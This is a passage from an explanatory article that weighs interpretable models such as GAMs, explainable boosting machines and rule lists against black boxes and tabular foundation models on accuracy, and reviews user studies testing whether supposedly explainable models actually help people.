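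The LSTM had a lower AUC than logistic regression, but the simulated cut turned away fewer graduates when it was based on the LSTM. AUC measures how well a model ranks all students, whereas the cut depended only on who was in the bottom tenth of each programme. A chart like DARPA's would therefore have to place the LSTM above or below logistic regression depending on the model's purpose.

Denmark might still choose logistic regression. Under the European Union's AI Act, admissions systems count as high-risk and must allow human oversight. Nielsen and colleagues think logistic regression could meet the rules but are unsure whether a transformer could, because nobody can yet reliably explain what drives its decisions. Replacing the current rankings with logistic regression would bring in an estimated $86 million a year, almost three times the further gain from using the transformer instead.

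### How far the cases generalise

The researchers who ran these comparisons also chose them, and each team's preferred approach did well on its own data. Rudin helped create CORELS and competed in the FICO challenge, while Nielsen and colleagues were introducing the sequence method that came first in their study. This doesn't make the results wrong, but we can't infer from a handful of chosen cases how often interpretable models match complex ones.

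The cases also share noisy outcomes, which tend to favour simple models. Reoffending, default and dropping out all depend heavily on events that happen after the prediction. In Broward County, no method got much beyond 66% accuracy. A tie at that level can mean that those 13 features contained no further patterns for the complex models to learn, so we can infer little from it about data with strong but complicated patterns.

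Results from Broward County may not apply even to other data on reoffending. When Lin and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment under similar conditions, people and algorithms again performed about equally well, but on three other datasets the algorithms did better. Although the study compared algorithms with human judgement rather than simple models with complex ones, it gives reason not to treat one county's defendants as typical.

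Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, a group of criminologists and court officials, also replied to Dressel and Farid's study, which they read as an attack on statistical prediction in general. The success of a two-input model doesn't support such an attack, because that model makes statistical predictions too.

The most important similarity may be that people had already done much of the work of summarising the records before the algorithms started. "Number of prior offences", for example, reduces a criminal record to one number, and whoever chose that column decided what mattered in the record. A rule list can do well with such columns because each one is a good summary. The Danish transformer worked from something closer to the full record and extracted a little information that the summaries had left out.

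A lender with a few meaningful columns for each loan is in much the same position as the FICO entrants, so it has good reason to try a scoring system or an additive model first. A bank that holds every transaction its customers have made is closer to the Danish case. If a transformer trained on those transactions beats the bank's scoring system, analysts can look for a column that captures the missing information, such as the lowest balance in the past three months, and test whether adding it lets the scoring system match the transformer.

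## How large is the gap across many tabular datasets?

On tabular data, a good additive model often matches random forests and boosted trees or trails them by 0.01 to 0.02 AUC. The gap is much larger on some kinds of dataset. Other gaps look large only because researchers compared the black box with a weak interpretable model. Black boxes have also improved since 2025, as neural networks pretrained on synthetic tables have overtaken boosted trees.

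### A model made of curves

A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. For a risk, the formula is

log(risk ÷ (1 − risk)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

The left side is the log-odds, a scale on which effects can add up without pushing the risk below 0% or above 100%. β₀ is a starting level, and each f is the curve for one input. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

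The curves matter because many effects aren't linear. The lender from the earlier examples might find that risk falls steeply over an applicant's first two years in a job and hardly changes after that. Logistic regression fits a single straight line to this pattern, so it underestimates how much the second year lowers risk and overestimates the effect of the twentieth.

A plain GAM still can't represent an effect that depends on another input. For example, large debts may raise risk more for people with low incomes. Caruana, Lou and colleagues therefore add a few terms of the form f(x₁, x₂) for pairs of inputs in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. A reader can view each term as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the effect on risk.

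In an invented example, the lender's model would score one applicant like this:

| Term | Applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | – | −2.2 |
| Missed a payment | Yes | +1.2 |
| Debts | $30,000 | +0.5 |
| Income | $48,000 | −0.3 |
| Years in current job | 3 | −0.2 |
| Debts and income together | $30,000 and $48,000 | +0.3 |
| Total | – | −0.7 |

A total of −0.7 corresponds to a risk of 33%. The loan officer can see what each fact contributed and can use the debt curve to see how the risk would change if the applicant owed less. The model calculates its prediction from these contributions, so they can't be inconsistent with it in the way a post-hoc explanation can.

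### Thousands of small trees, one curve per input

The explanations above don't depend on how the curves were made. Statisticians have used smooth curves called splines since the 1980s. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Caruana and three other researchers described in 2019, builds them out of small decision trees instead. On the lender's 1,000 loans it would work roughly like this:

1. It predicts a risk of 10% for everybody, because 100 of the 1,000 loans ended in default.
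2. It calculates the error for each loan, which is the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) minus the predicted risk.
3. It grows a tiny tree that predicts these errors from one input only, such as missed payments. Borrowers who missed a payment defaulted 30% of the time and the others 5% of the time, so the average errors are +0.20 and −0.05.
4. It adds a small fraction of these numbers to the curve for missed payments. With a fraction of one tenth, the curve would rise by 0.02 for people who missed a payment and fall by 0.005 for everyone else.
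5. It recalculates the errors and does the same for the next input, and it keeps going round all the inputs until its predictions for held-back loans stop improving.

The small steps keep the program from attributing the whole pattern to the first input it fits. Borrowers with large debts also tend to miss payments, so if the program fitted missed payments completely before it fitted debts, the debt curve would capture little of the pattern.

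An ordinary boosted model works in a similar way, but each of its trees can use several inputs. One tree might combine missed payments, income and debts, and after a few hundred such trees nobody can separate the effect of income from the rest. An EBM may also grow thousands of trees, but each uses only one input, so all the trees for income add up to a single curve, and a reader only has to look at the curve.

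Once the curves are finished, the program keeps them and ranks every pair of inputs by how well it accounts for the remaining errors. Caruana and colleagues use held-back data to decide how many of the top pairs to include. They also repeat the fitting on 100 random samples of the data and average the results. The spread of those results gives each curve error bars, which show where it rests on too few cases to be trusted.

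### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of such a model dates from the mid-1990s, when a large project tested whether machine learning could identify which pneumonia patients needed to be hospitalized. Neural nets predicted deaths best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues recall that the project still chose logistic regression because a different program had learned a strange rule from the data: patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

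Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a model that used this pattern to decide who could safely go home would have sent home some of the people in most danger.

The researchers could have repaired the neural nets, for example by removing the asthma column, but they rejected the nets because they couldn't tell what other similar patterns the nets had learned.

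In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which has 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also tried a newer and much larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
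|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On pneumonia, the GAM with pairwise interactions correctly ranked about 12 more pairs of patients in every 1,000 than the random forest. The test group probably included only about 470 deaths, so this small lead may be partly luck, and it is safer to call the result a tie. On readmission, the GAM tied almost exactly with LogitBoost.

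In the readmission column, the gap also depends heavily on which interpretable model is compared with LogitBoost. Someone who used only logistic regression would conclude that a hospital loses 31 pairs in every 1,000 by choosing an interpretable model, but the loss with the GAM with pairs is too small to matter.

The table omits the neural nets of the 1990s, which Caruana and colleagues say had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this same pneumonia dataset. That would put them at about 0.86, level with the GAM with pairs. The 2015 study didn't return to the dataset on which the neural nets had led by 0.09, so it doesn't show whether curves and pairs would have closed that larger gap. Like the researchers behind CORELS and the Danish transformer, Caruana and colleagues were also testing their own method.

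### What the curves showed

The finished pneumonia model has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs and one for each of 10 pairs of inputs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. The age curve is low for patients under 50 and peaks at about 85. The two levels differ by 0.6. If the scores are log-odds, as they usually are in this kind of model, that difference would multiply the odds of death by about 1.8.

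The asthma curve shows a lower risk for patients with asthma, so the model had learned the same dangerous pattern as the program in the 1990s, but this time a doctor could see it. Caruana and colleagues point out that one can delete the term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without retraining anything else.

Other curves looked suspicious too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also got help sooner. In the abstract of an AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the 1990s neural net had also learned the chest pain pattern. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-learning program happened not to find it. This supports the decision not to use the neural net, because fixing the asthma problem alone would not have made it safe.

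The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when the researchers checked, they found no patients with a recorded heart rate in that range. The records apparently used 0 for any heart rate that seemed normal or wasn't measured, and 91% of patients had a 0.

These repairs complicate the vertical axis of the DARPA chart. The patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so a repaired model, which treats asthma as dangerous, will probably rank some of them wrongly and have a slightly lower AUC than the original. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the original model is right for an insurer, which needs to know who will die given the care patients actually receive. It needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment.

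The curves can also mislead. Suppose the lender records both income and income tax, which rise together. A GAM could put the whole effect into the income curve, put it into the tax curve, or divide it between them, and its predictions would hardly change. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describes several similar ambiguities and argues for restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that GAMs with about the same accuracy can describe the same data quite differently. So although a curve shows the lender what its model uses, it may not be the only reasonable interpretation of the records.

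Size is another limit. The readmission data have thousands of inputs, so although a doctor could look up any one curve, nobody is going to read them all.

### Seventeen pairs in a thousand

The pneumonia study compares models on two medical problems. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the September 2026 study that turned explanations into predictors, gives an average over more datasets. It used 13, eight of which have yes-or-no outcomes, so an AUC can be calculated for them. These eight are fairly small, with 270 to 5,404 rows.

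| Model | Average AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 | 83 |
| GAM without pairs | 0.900 | 100 |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 117 |

The lender has 90,000 possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, so the black box's lead of 17 pairs in 1,000 would amount to about 1,500 pairs.

The gap of 17 pairs in 1,000 can look large or small depending on the measure. The GAM ranks about a fifth more pairs wrongly than the black box does. But random ranking would get 500 of the 1,000 pairs right, and the GAM achieves 96% of the black box's improvement over random ranking (400 ÷ 417). Even the linear model achieves 92%.

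These percentages resemble a much older result. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on datasets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection.

The gap between the best models of each kind may be somewhat smaller or larger than 0.017. It could be smaller because the study attributes the gap to interactions between inputs, and its GAM had no terms for pairs of inputs. Adding them might have closed part of the gap. It could be larger because 0.917 is the average of four tuned black boxes: a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine. A lender would test all four and keep the best, which would probably score higher than their average.

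A single dataset, like the roof photographs in the earlier example, could also account for most of the average difference. If the GAM tied with the black box on seven datasets and trailed by 0.136 on the eighth, the average difference would still be 0.017.

The choice of datasets matters too. The researchers favoured datasets with many continuous inputs and left out a well-known set of 1,000 German credit applicants, because most of its columns take only two values once each category gets its own column. A straight line can fit any two points, so a GAM without pairs can do little on those columns that a linear model can't. Leaving the dataset out was sensible for a study of explanation methods, but it removed the one that most resembles the lender's records.

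### Twelve interpretable models on 216 datasets

A fair measure of the gap needs the best interpretable model, and researchers have only recently compared many interpretable models with each other. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, such as prices, and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They count sixteen methods, but four appear on both lists, so there are twelve different ones.

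They divided each dataset into four parts. They trained on two, tuned the settings on the third and tested on the fourth, rotating the parts until each had been used for testing. They tried up to 50 combinations of settings for each method. This took more than 700,000 training runs in total.

For numerical outcomes, the EBM ranked first, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and then by a GAM whose curves come from neural networks and a regression that includes squares and products of the inputs. Single trees and ordinary linear models did worse. The EBM's lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant when the researchers compared scores rather than ranks.

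For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM was slightly ahead and the other methods' results overlapped, apart from naive Bayes, which did badly. Billa and colleagues looked for properties of a dataset, such as its size or how evenly its cases divide between the two outcomes, that would predict the best method, and found none that worked reliably. They advise people with such data to train several models and compare them.

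The study includes no black boxes, so it doesn't measure the gap directly. But it shows that, at least for numerical outcomes, a comparison will overstate the gap if it uses only a linear regression or a single tree to represent interpretable models. Breiman's comparison of trees with forests has this weakness, and so does any copy of the DARPA chart that puts decision trees at the explainable end.

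Billa and colleagues also tested one of Rudin's main complaints, that researchers judge interpretable models by old, greedy programs such as CART. They compared greedy trees with those from GOSDT, a program Rudin helped develop that searches for the best small tree as a whole. The greedy trees were only slightly more accurate. GOSDT's trees were much smaller, and so easier to read, but took up to 100 times as long to train. The comparison puts GOSDT at a slight disadvantage because it had only five minutes for its final training on each dataset, but most people who build models face similar limits.

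### An EBM with its pairs switched off

A small difference in settings can reverse a result. The researchers who introduced the neural-network GAM reported that it could beat the EBM, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues usually found the opposite. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's EBM settings, which allowed no pairs. An EBM without pairs is still a good model, but most people use the name for one that includes them.

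The same thing can happen when people compare interpretable models with black boxes, and some published numbers show how much tuning can matter. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that scores methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each method is compared with the others on every dataset, and the one with the smaller error wins. A 400-point lead means about ten expected wins for every loss. In one of the paper's tables, LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, scores 1,450 after tuning and 1,532 when it also averages several tuned versions. The averaged version would beat the single one on about 62% of datasets, even though both consist of boosted trees.

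If a researcher tunes the black box for several hours but runs the EBM once with its default settings, part of the measured gap will be due to the tuning. The reverse can also happen, as in the Broward County tests, where the black boxes ran on default settings.

A random forest can also be a weak baseline. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that TabArena fixes the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000. A tuned and averaged LightGBM is rated 1,532, which implies about 21 wins over that forest for every loss. A lender who finds that a scoring system matches an untuned forest has therefore not yet shown that it matches the best black box.

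### Black boxes that arrive already trained

Until recently, boosted trees were usually the best black box. Their main challengers are tabular foundation models, neural networks trained on a huge number of artificial tables before being applied to a real one. TabPFN is the best-known series.

Cheng and colleagues, for example, trained their neural network, TabAbax, on artificial tables. A program generates each table from a random network of causes and effects linked by random formulas, and discards tables in which nothing helps predict the outcome. The neural network receives some of the rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the rest. Training on a vast number of tables took around 3,000 hours of processor time on specialised chips.

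The lender could then give the network its 1,000 past loans together with a new applicant and get back the applicant's risk. The network's weights don't change. It uses the old loans as examples, much as a chatbot can pick up a pattern from examples in a question.

These models have improved quickly. In the TabArena table from 2025, TabPFN's second version had a rating of 1,414, below LightGBM and CatBoost, another program for boosted trees. (It did come first on 11 datasets, more than any of the methods rated above it.) *TabPFN-3* (2026) followed in May 2026, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) in September. The September report, which comes from the model's developers, gives these results for all 51 TabArena datasets:

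| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 1,631 | 11.0% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 7.0% |

A lead of 235 Elo points means TabPFN-3.5 should beat TabPFN-3 on about four datasets in five. Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not on the size of its wins, so a model that is better by 0.001 on every dataset will have a very high rating.

The last column gives a better idea of the size of the gain, which is real but much smaller than it looks from the ratings. Improvability is the percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce a model's error, averaged over the datasets. If the best method has 11% less error than TabPFN-3 and 7% less than TabPFN-3.5, the newer model has roughly 4% less error than the older one (0.89 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.96). For a lender with an AUC of 0.80, which means 200 wrongly ranked pairs in 1,000, a 4% reduction would correct eight or nine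 of them.

The gain may also depend on the type of outcome. The report on TabPFN-3 gives it a rating of 1,660 on the 38 TabArena datasets with categorical outcomes and 1,827 on the 13 with numerical outcomes. The second rating is very uncertain because it is based on so few datasets. But TabAbax shows a similar pattern, with a rating of 1,676 overall and 2,024 for numerical outcomes.

Elo ratings don't convert into AUC, so the lender can't use them to work out how much it would lose by using an EBM. Running a foundation model once on the lender's own loans would be more informative, and it is quick. TabPFN-3.5 takes about two seconds of preparation per 1,000 rows, whereas the tuned LightGBM took about seven minutes in the 2025 table.

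Foundation models weaken one of the better arguments for simple models, that complex ones tend to fit chance patterns in small datasets. A pretrained network has learned from artificial tables which kinds of pattern are plausible, so it relies less on the lender's 1,000 loans. A slower version of TabPFN-3.5 also has the highest rating on the 36 smaller TabArena datasets, which have between 500 and 10,000 training rows. If a scoring system ties with a forest on a small dataset, we can no longer assume that it would tie with every other black box.

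Foundation models are also harder to explain than the models they replace. The lender's forest was too large to read, but it was still a fixed set of questions about loans. A foundation model makes each prediction by passing the new applicant and all the old loans through a large network that contains nothing specific to lending. An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan could get only a post-hoc explanation.

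Good ratings on TabArena may not carry over fully to a bank, because a lender trains on old loans and predicts new ones, and the economy may have changed in between. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, includes tests that train on earlier data and predict later data. Foundation models also do well there, and Cheng and colleagues rank TabAbax tenth of 41 methods, but benchmark averages are weak evidence of how a particular model will perform in the next recession.

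### Where the gap is large

In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) report results that vary far more across seven datasets than an average would suggest. They measure performance with the macro F1 score. F1 combines the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right with the share of that class's members that it finds. "Macro" means that rare classes count as much as common ones. XGBoost is another program for boosted trees.

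| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| German credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Adult incomes | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam emails | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Types of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
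| Phases of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

On the German credit data, which the September 2026 study left out, XGBoost leads logistic regression by only 0.015. The random forest in the same comparison scored 0.657, well below logistic regression. A lender with similar records would have done better with the simpler logistic regression than with the forest.

The car ratings show how much a poor baseline can exaggerate the gap. XGBoost leads logistic regression by 0.616 but a decision tree by only 0.042. If the study had tested only logistic regression, the car data would look like the strongest evidence for the trade-off in the table. Logistic regression's low score of 0.358 may reflect how the researchers turned categories into numbers, since every column is a category.

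The gaps for forests and gestures are harder to dismiss, because both interpretable models are far behind. These datasets differ from the credit data in several ways, including having more than two classes. The forest data contain 581,012 rows, enough for a complex model to learn fine distinctions. The gesture data consist of 32 numerical measurements, and the relationship between a hand's speed and the phase of a gesture probably depends on the hand's direction and on what the rest of the body is doing.

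That last difference is likely to matter most for additive models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that GAMs lose performance where interactions among many inputs dominate, but stay competitive on tabular data, particularly when the datasets are small. Adding terms for pairs of inputs captures only some of these interactions. In the earlier example, where the outcome depends on whether the number of "yes" answers to ten questions is even, no single question or pair of questions carries any information about the outcome, so an EBM would do no better than chance.

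Elhadri and colleagues did not test a GAM, so we don't know how much of the gap on the forest and gesture data an EBM would close. Billa and colleagues examined when interpretable models perform poorly on numerical outcomes. Linear models fell behind when the relationships were curved, but GAMs still performed well. EBMs did worse on datasets with many columns and few rows. When one input was strongly related to the outcome, all the methods performed about equally.

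Elhadri and colleagues' model, XNNTAB, almost closes the gap on gestures, with a score of 0.634. They train a neural network, break its internal signals down into simpler features, and then use a separate program to describe each feature with a short rule, such as "unmarried, under 35 and less than 12 years of education". The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. They call the model fully interpretable.

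This is too generous, because a person would have to read about 32 rules to follow one prediction on the gesture data, and about 115 on the forest data. The rules are also post-hoc descriptions of the features, and Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that they are not always complete, so a rule may describe only some of the cases that activate its feature. On these two datasets the researchers kept most of the accuracy of a black box, but their model is much harder to read than a tree or a set of curves.

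The lender can test logistic regression, a GAM, a GAM with pairs and a well-tuned black box on the same held-back loans to find out what kind of pattern an interpretable model would miss. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with simple models and using GAMs as a gradual step towards complex ones. If the AUCs were 0.80, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.84, the lender would learn that it needs curves, that pairs help slightly and that the black box adds nothing. If the black box reached 0.90, the 0.06 gap would probably come from combinations of three or more inputs, and adjusting the curves would not close it.

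## Are the models ranked as explainable easier for people to use?

The benchmarks and case studies concern the chart's performance axis. Other researchers have tested the explainability axis by showing models to people, and their results only partly support DARPA's order. People can work out what a short, visible formula will predict, but in some experiments, seeing the formula made them worse at noticing its mistakes.

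### What it means to follow a model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves. He pointed out that people use "transparent" to mean at least three different things.

The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. This depends more on a model's size than on its type. If the lender from the earlier examples put 2,000 columns into a logistic regression, a loan officer would have to add up 2,000 products for each applicant. A neural net with three inputs and two hidden units has only 11 numbers, so the officer could run it on a pocket calculator. A decision tree with 1,000 final groups might need only ten questions to score an applicant, but nobody could keep the whole tree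 in mind.

Decomposability means that each input, weight and step makes sense by itself. Linear models often lose this property because analysts have to build complicated inputs to make them accurate. Even the weight on a simple input can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. One can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep learning. Lipton accepts that linear models are more transparent in this sense, though this is unlikely to matter to a refused applicant.

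He concludes that choosing between a linear model and a deep network often means giving up one kind of transparency for another, since the network can work from raw inputs that people understand. This is reasonable for hospital records, where the raw inputs are things like heart rate, but less convincing for photographs, where the raw inputs are pixels.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) offers a formal defence of the usual ranking. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work, in the worst case, to answer questions about its predictions, such as what is the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval. Under standard assumptions, linear models and trees are both strictly more interpretable than neural networks by this definition, but neither linear models nor trees clearly rank above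 the other. This supports the order of the two ends of DARPA's chart. It doesn't show that people would rank the models the same way, because a computer can quickly search a tree with thousands of branches that no loan officer could read.

### Ratings from medical students

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, asked people directly. They combined several published versions of the trade-off, including one of Gunning's, into a single assumed order. From least to most explainable, the order is deep networks, ensembles, support vector machines, decision trees and linear regression.

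They then trained one model of each type on two medical problems. The easier one was detecting heart disease from 13 facts about each of 303 patients, and the harder one was detecting tumours in 3,762 brain scans. Medical students saw a picture of how each model had reached particular predictions and rated that explanation from 1 to 7. The pictures used only what each type of model provides without extra tools. After the researchers removed careless responses, 100 students remained for the heart data and 101 for the scans.

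| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Scans: accuracy | Scans: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| SVM | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Deep network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

The students' ratings fall into three groups instead of along a curve. The tree and the forest come first, linear regression and the SVM are in the middle, and the deep network is last. Linear regression, which should have been the easiest to explain, was rated below the tree and the forest even though it was also the least accurate model on both problems. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, an earlier paper by the same team (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021), also found the trade-off "much less gradual" for users than people assume.

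The forest's high rating is the most surprising result and the least reliable. Herm and colleagues showed the students only some of the forest's 100 trees, and these naturally looked much like the single tree. The deep network was almost certain to get a low rating because it came with no explanation. Linear regression was also a poor representative of simple models on the brain scans, since always answering "no tumour" would have been right 55% of the time.

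A second experiment shows how much the ratings depend on presentation. Another 98 people rated explanations of the same deep network on the brain scans. With no explanation, the network again got a median rating of 2. It got 3 with a picture of the areas it generally relies on, and 6 with either a map of the areas that mattered for the particular scan or a set of similar scans with the network's answers. Changing only the explanation could therefore move the network from the bottom of the scale to the level of the decision tree on the heart data.

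DARPA would probably have welcomed this result, since its programme funded explanations of this kind. But Herm and colleagues wanted to learn which explanations people prefer, whether or not they are correct, and they state that they measured perception rather than understanding. A student might therefore give a 6 to a clear map that highlights the wrong part of the brain.

### Predicting what a model will do

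Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested how well people understood models by asking them questions with right answers. They used two public datasets. One has 1,044 records of Portuguese school students, and the models predicted who would fail the final year so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other has 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, and the models predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000 so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

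The researchers trained seven types of model on each dataset. They assumed that the school could tutor only a quarter of its students and that the assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses. So besides accuracy, they measured precision in the top quarter, which is how often a model was right about the cases it flagged there. They showed participants only three of the models.

| Model | Shown to participants? | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
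|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | Yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | Yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | Yes | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

In both cases, the best black box was only 0.01 more accurate than the best interpretable model. The one large gap was in precision on the houses, where XGBoost scored 0.07 higher than the decision tree. That gap depends on the measure, because the top quarter of XGBoost's list contained 77% of all the expensive houses, compared with 74% for the best interpretable models.

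For the user study, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person used a black box, which was the random forest, and an interpretable system, which was either a tree diagram or the formula of a linear regression. Some people saw the random forest with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each input pushed a prediction up or down, and others saw it without.

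People did two tasks with each system. First they read the profile of a student or house and predicted how the system would classify it. Then they saw a profile with the system's answer and named the input that most influenced its answers overall. They also rated how well they understood the system and how confusing they found it.

On the first task, there was no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models. This is odd, because anyone who followed the branches of the tree diagram correctly would have reached the tree's answer. But each comparison used about 160 people, who gave one answer per system, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points.

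The second task produced larger differences between individual models. These are the shares of people who named the right input:

| System | Students | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78% | 26% |
| Linear regression | 94% | 85% |
| Random forest | 87% | 63% |
| Random forest with SHAP | 96% | 85% |

Bell and colleagues report that black boxes and interpretable models didn't differ significantly on this task either. For the houses, this is hard to reconcile with their own counts of 120 right answers out of 160 for the forest and 91 out of 160 for the interpretable models. People also rated the interpretable systems as significantly more confusing in both studies, although the paper's discussion says there was no difference on any of the four measures. If anything, the headline finding of "no difference" overstates how well the interpretable models did.

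The researchers propose two reasons. One is that extra information can overwhelm people. In the school study, 41 of the 77 people who saw the linear formula said they were confused, compared with 14 of the 69 who saw the forest without SHAP. Confused people generally did worse at predicting what the system would do. (It could also be the other way round, with people reporting confusion because they had struggled with the task.)

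The other reason is that people misread the displays meant to make these models clear. An input that a decision tree uses once at the top can matter less overall than one it uses in several places lower down. Yet many people assumed that the question at the top was the most important, or picked an input near the bottom instead.

But everyone in the study, including those with the forest, had also seen a ranking of the inputs by importance. That ranking contained the answer to the second task, so people with the forest could do well without understanding the forest. The task mainly tested whether people remembered the ranking or let the diagram distract them. Bell and colleagues concede that the wording also confused some participants, because the task showed them a single house but asked about the whole model.

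They conclude that there was no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that interpretable models were no more explainable than black boxes. The evidence supports this only for a tree diagram and a linear formula that people saw for a few minutes. They didn't test a scoring system, a short rule list or a GAM, the models Rudin and Caruana would have recommended. The forest also came with explanations, so the study can't show that people understand black boxes without help.

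### Bathrooms in Manhattan

A loan officer who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when that output is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested these abilities separately in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

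Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. Some were given a version with two inputs, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others were given one with eight. Half saw the formula, while the rest saw only its predictions. The two versions were almost equally accurate and gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

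In the first experiment, 1,250 people looked at 12 apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

As expected, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing its predictions. But those who saw the eight-input formula were the worst, behind even people who saw no formula. Seeing all the weights apparently didn't help when there were too many to use.

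Seeing the simple formula didn't make people follow the model more closely, either. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's answer.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

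In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer hurt their performance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had drawn attention away from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they tested this by warning some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again than those who didn't, but with the warning there was no significant difference between the two groups.

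This is the most careful of the user studies, but it reveals little about complex models because the hidden model was the same linear regression with its formula concealed. Participants were in the position of a defendant scored by COMPAS, whose formula is secret, rather than a lender using a 500-tree forest. The experiments show that publishing a formula can distract people from the case in front of them, but not whether a forest with a post-hoc explanation would distract them more or less.

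### Three fraud analysts and some nonsense explanations

Many researchers distrust studies of this kind. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) object to artificial tasks such as guessing a model's output, to stand-ins for the real users, and to ratings instead of measured results. They criticize the apartment experiments for using an unrealistic task and Bell's study for using people without the right expertise. The criticism of Bell's study is a bit harsh, since its participants did work in schools and real estate. But none of them was deciding about a student they knew, and they spent only nine or ten minutes on the whole survey.

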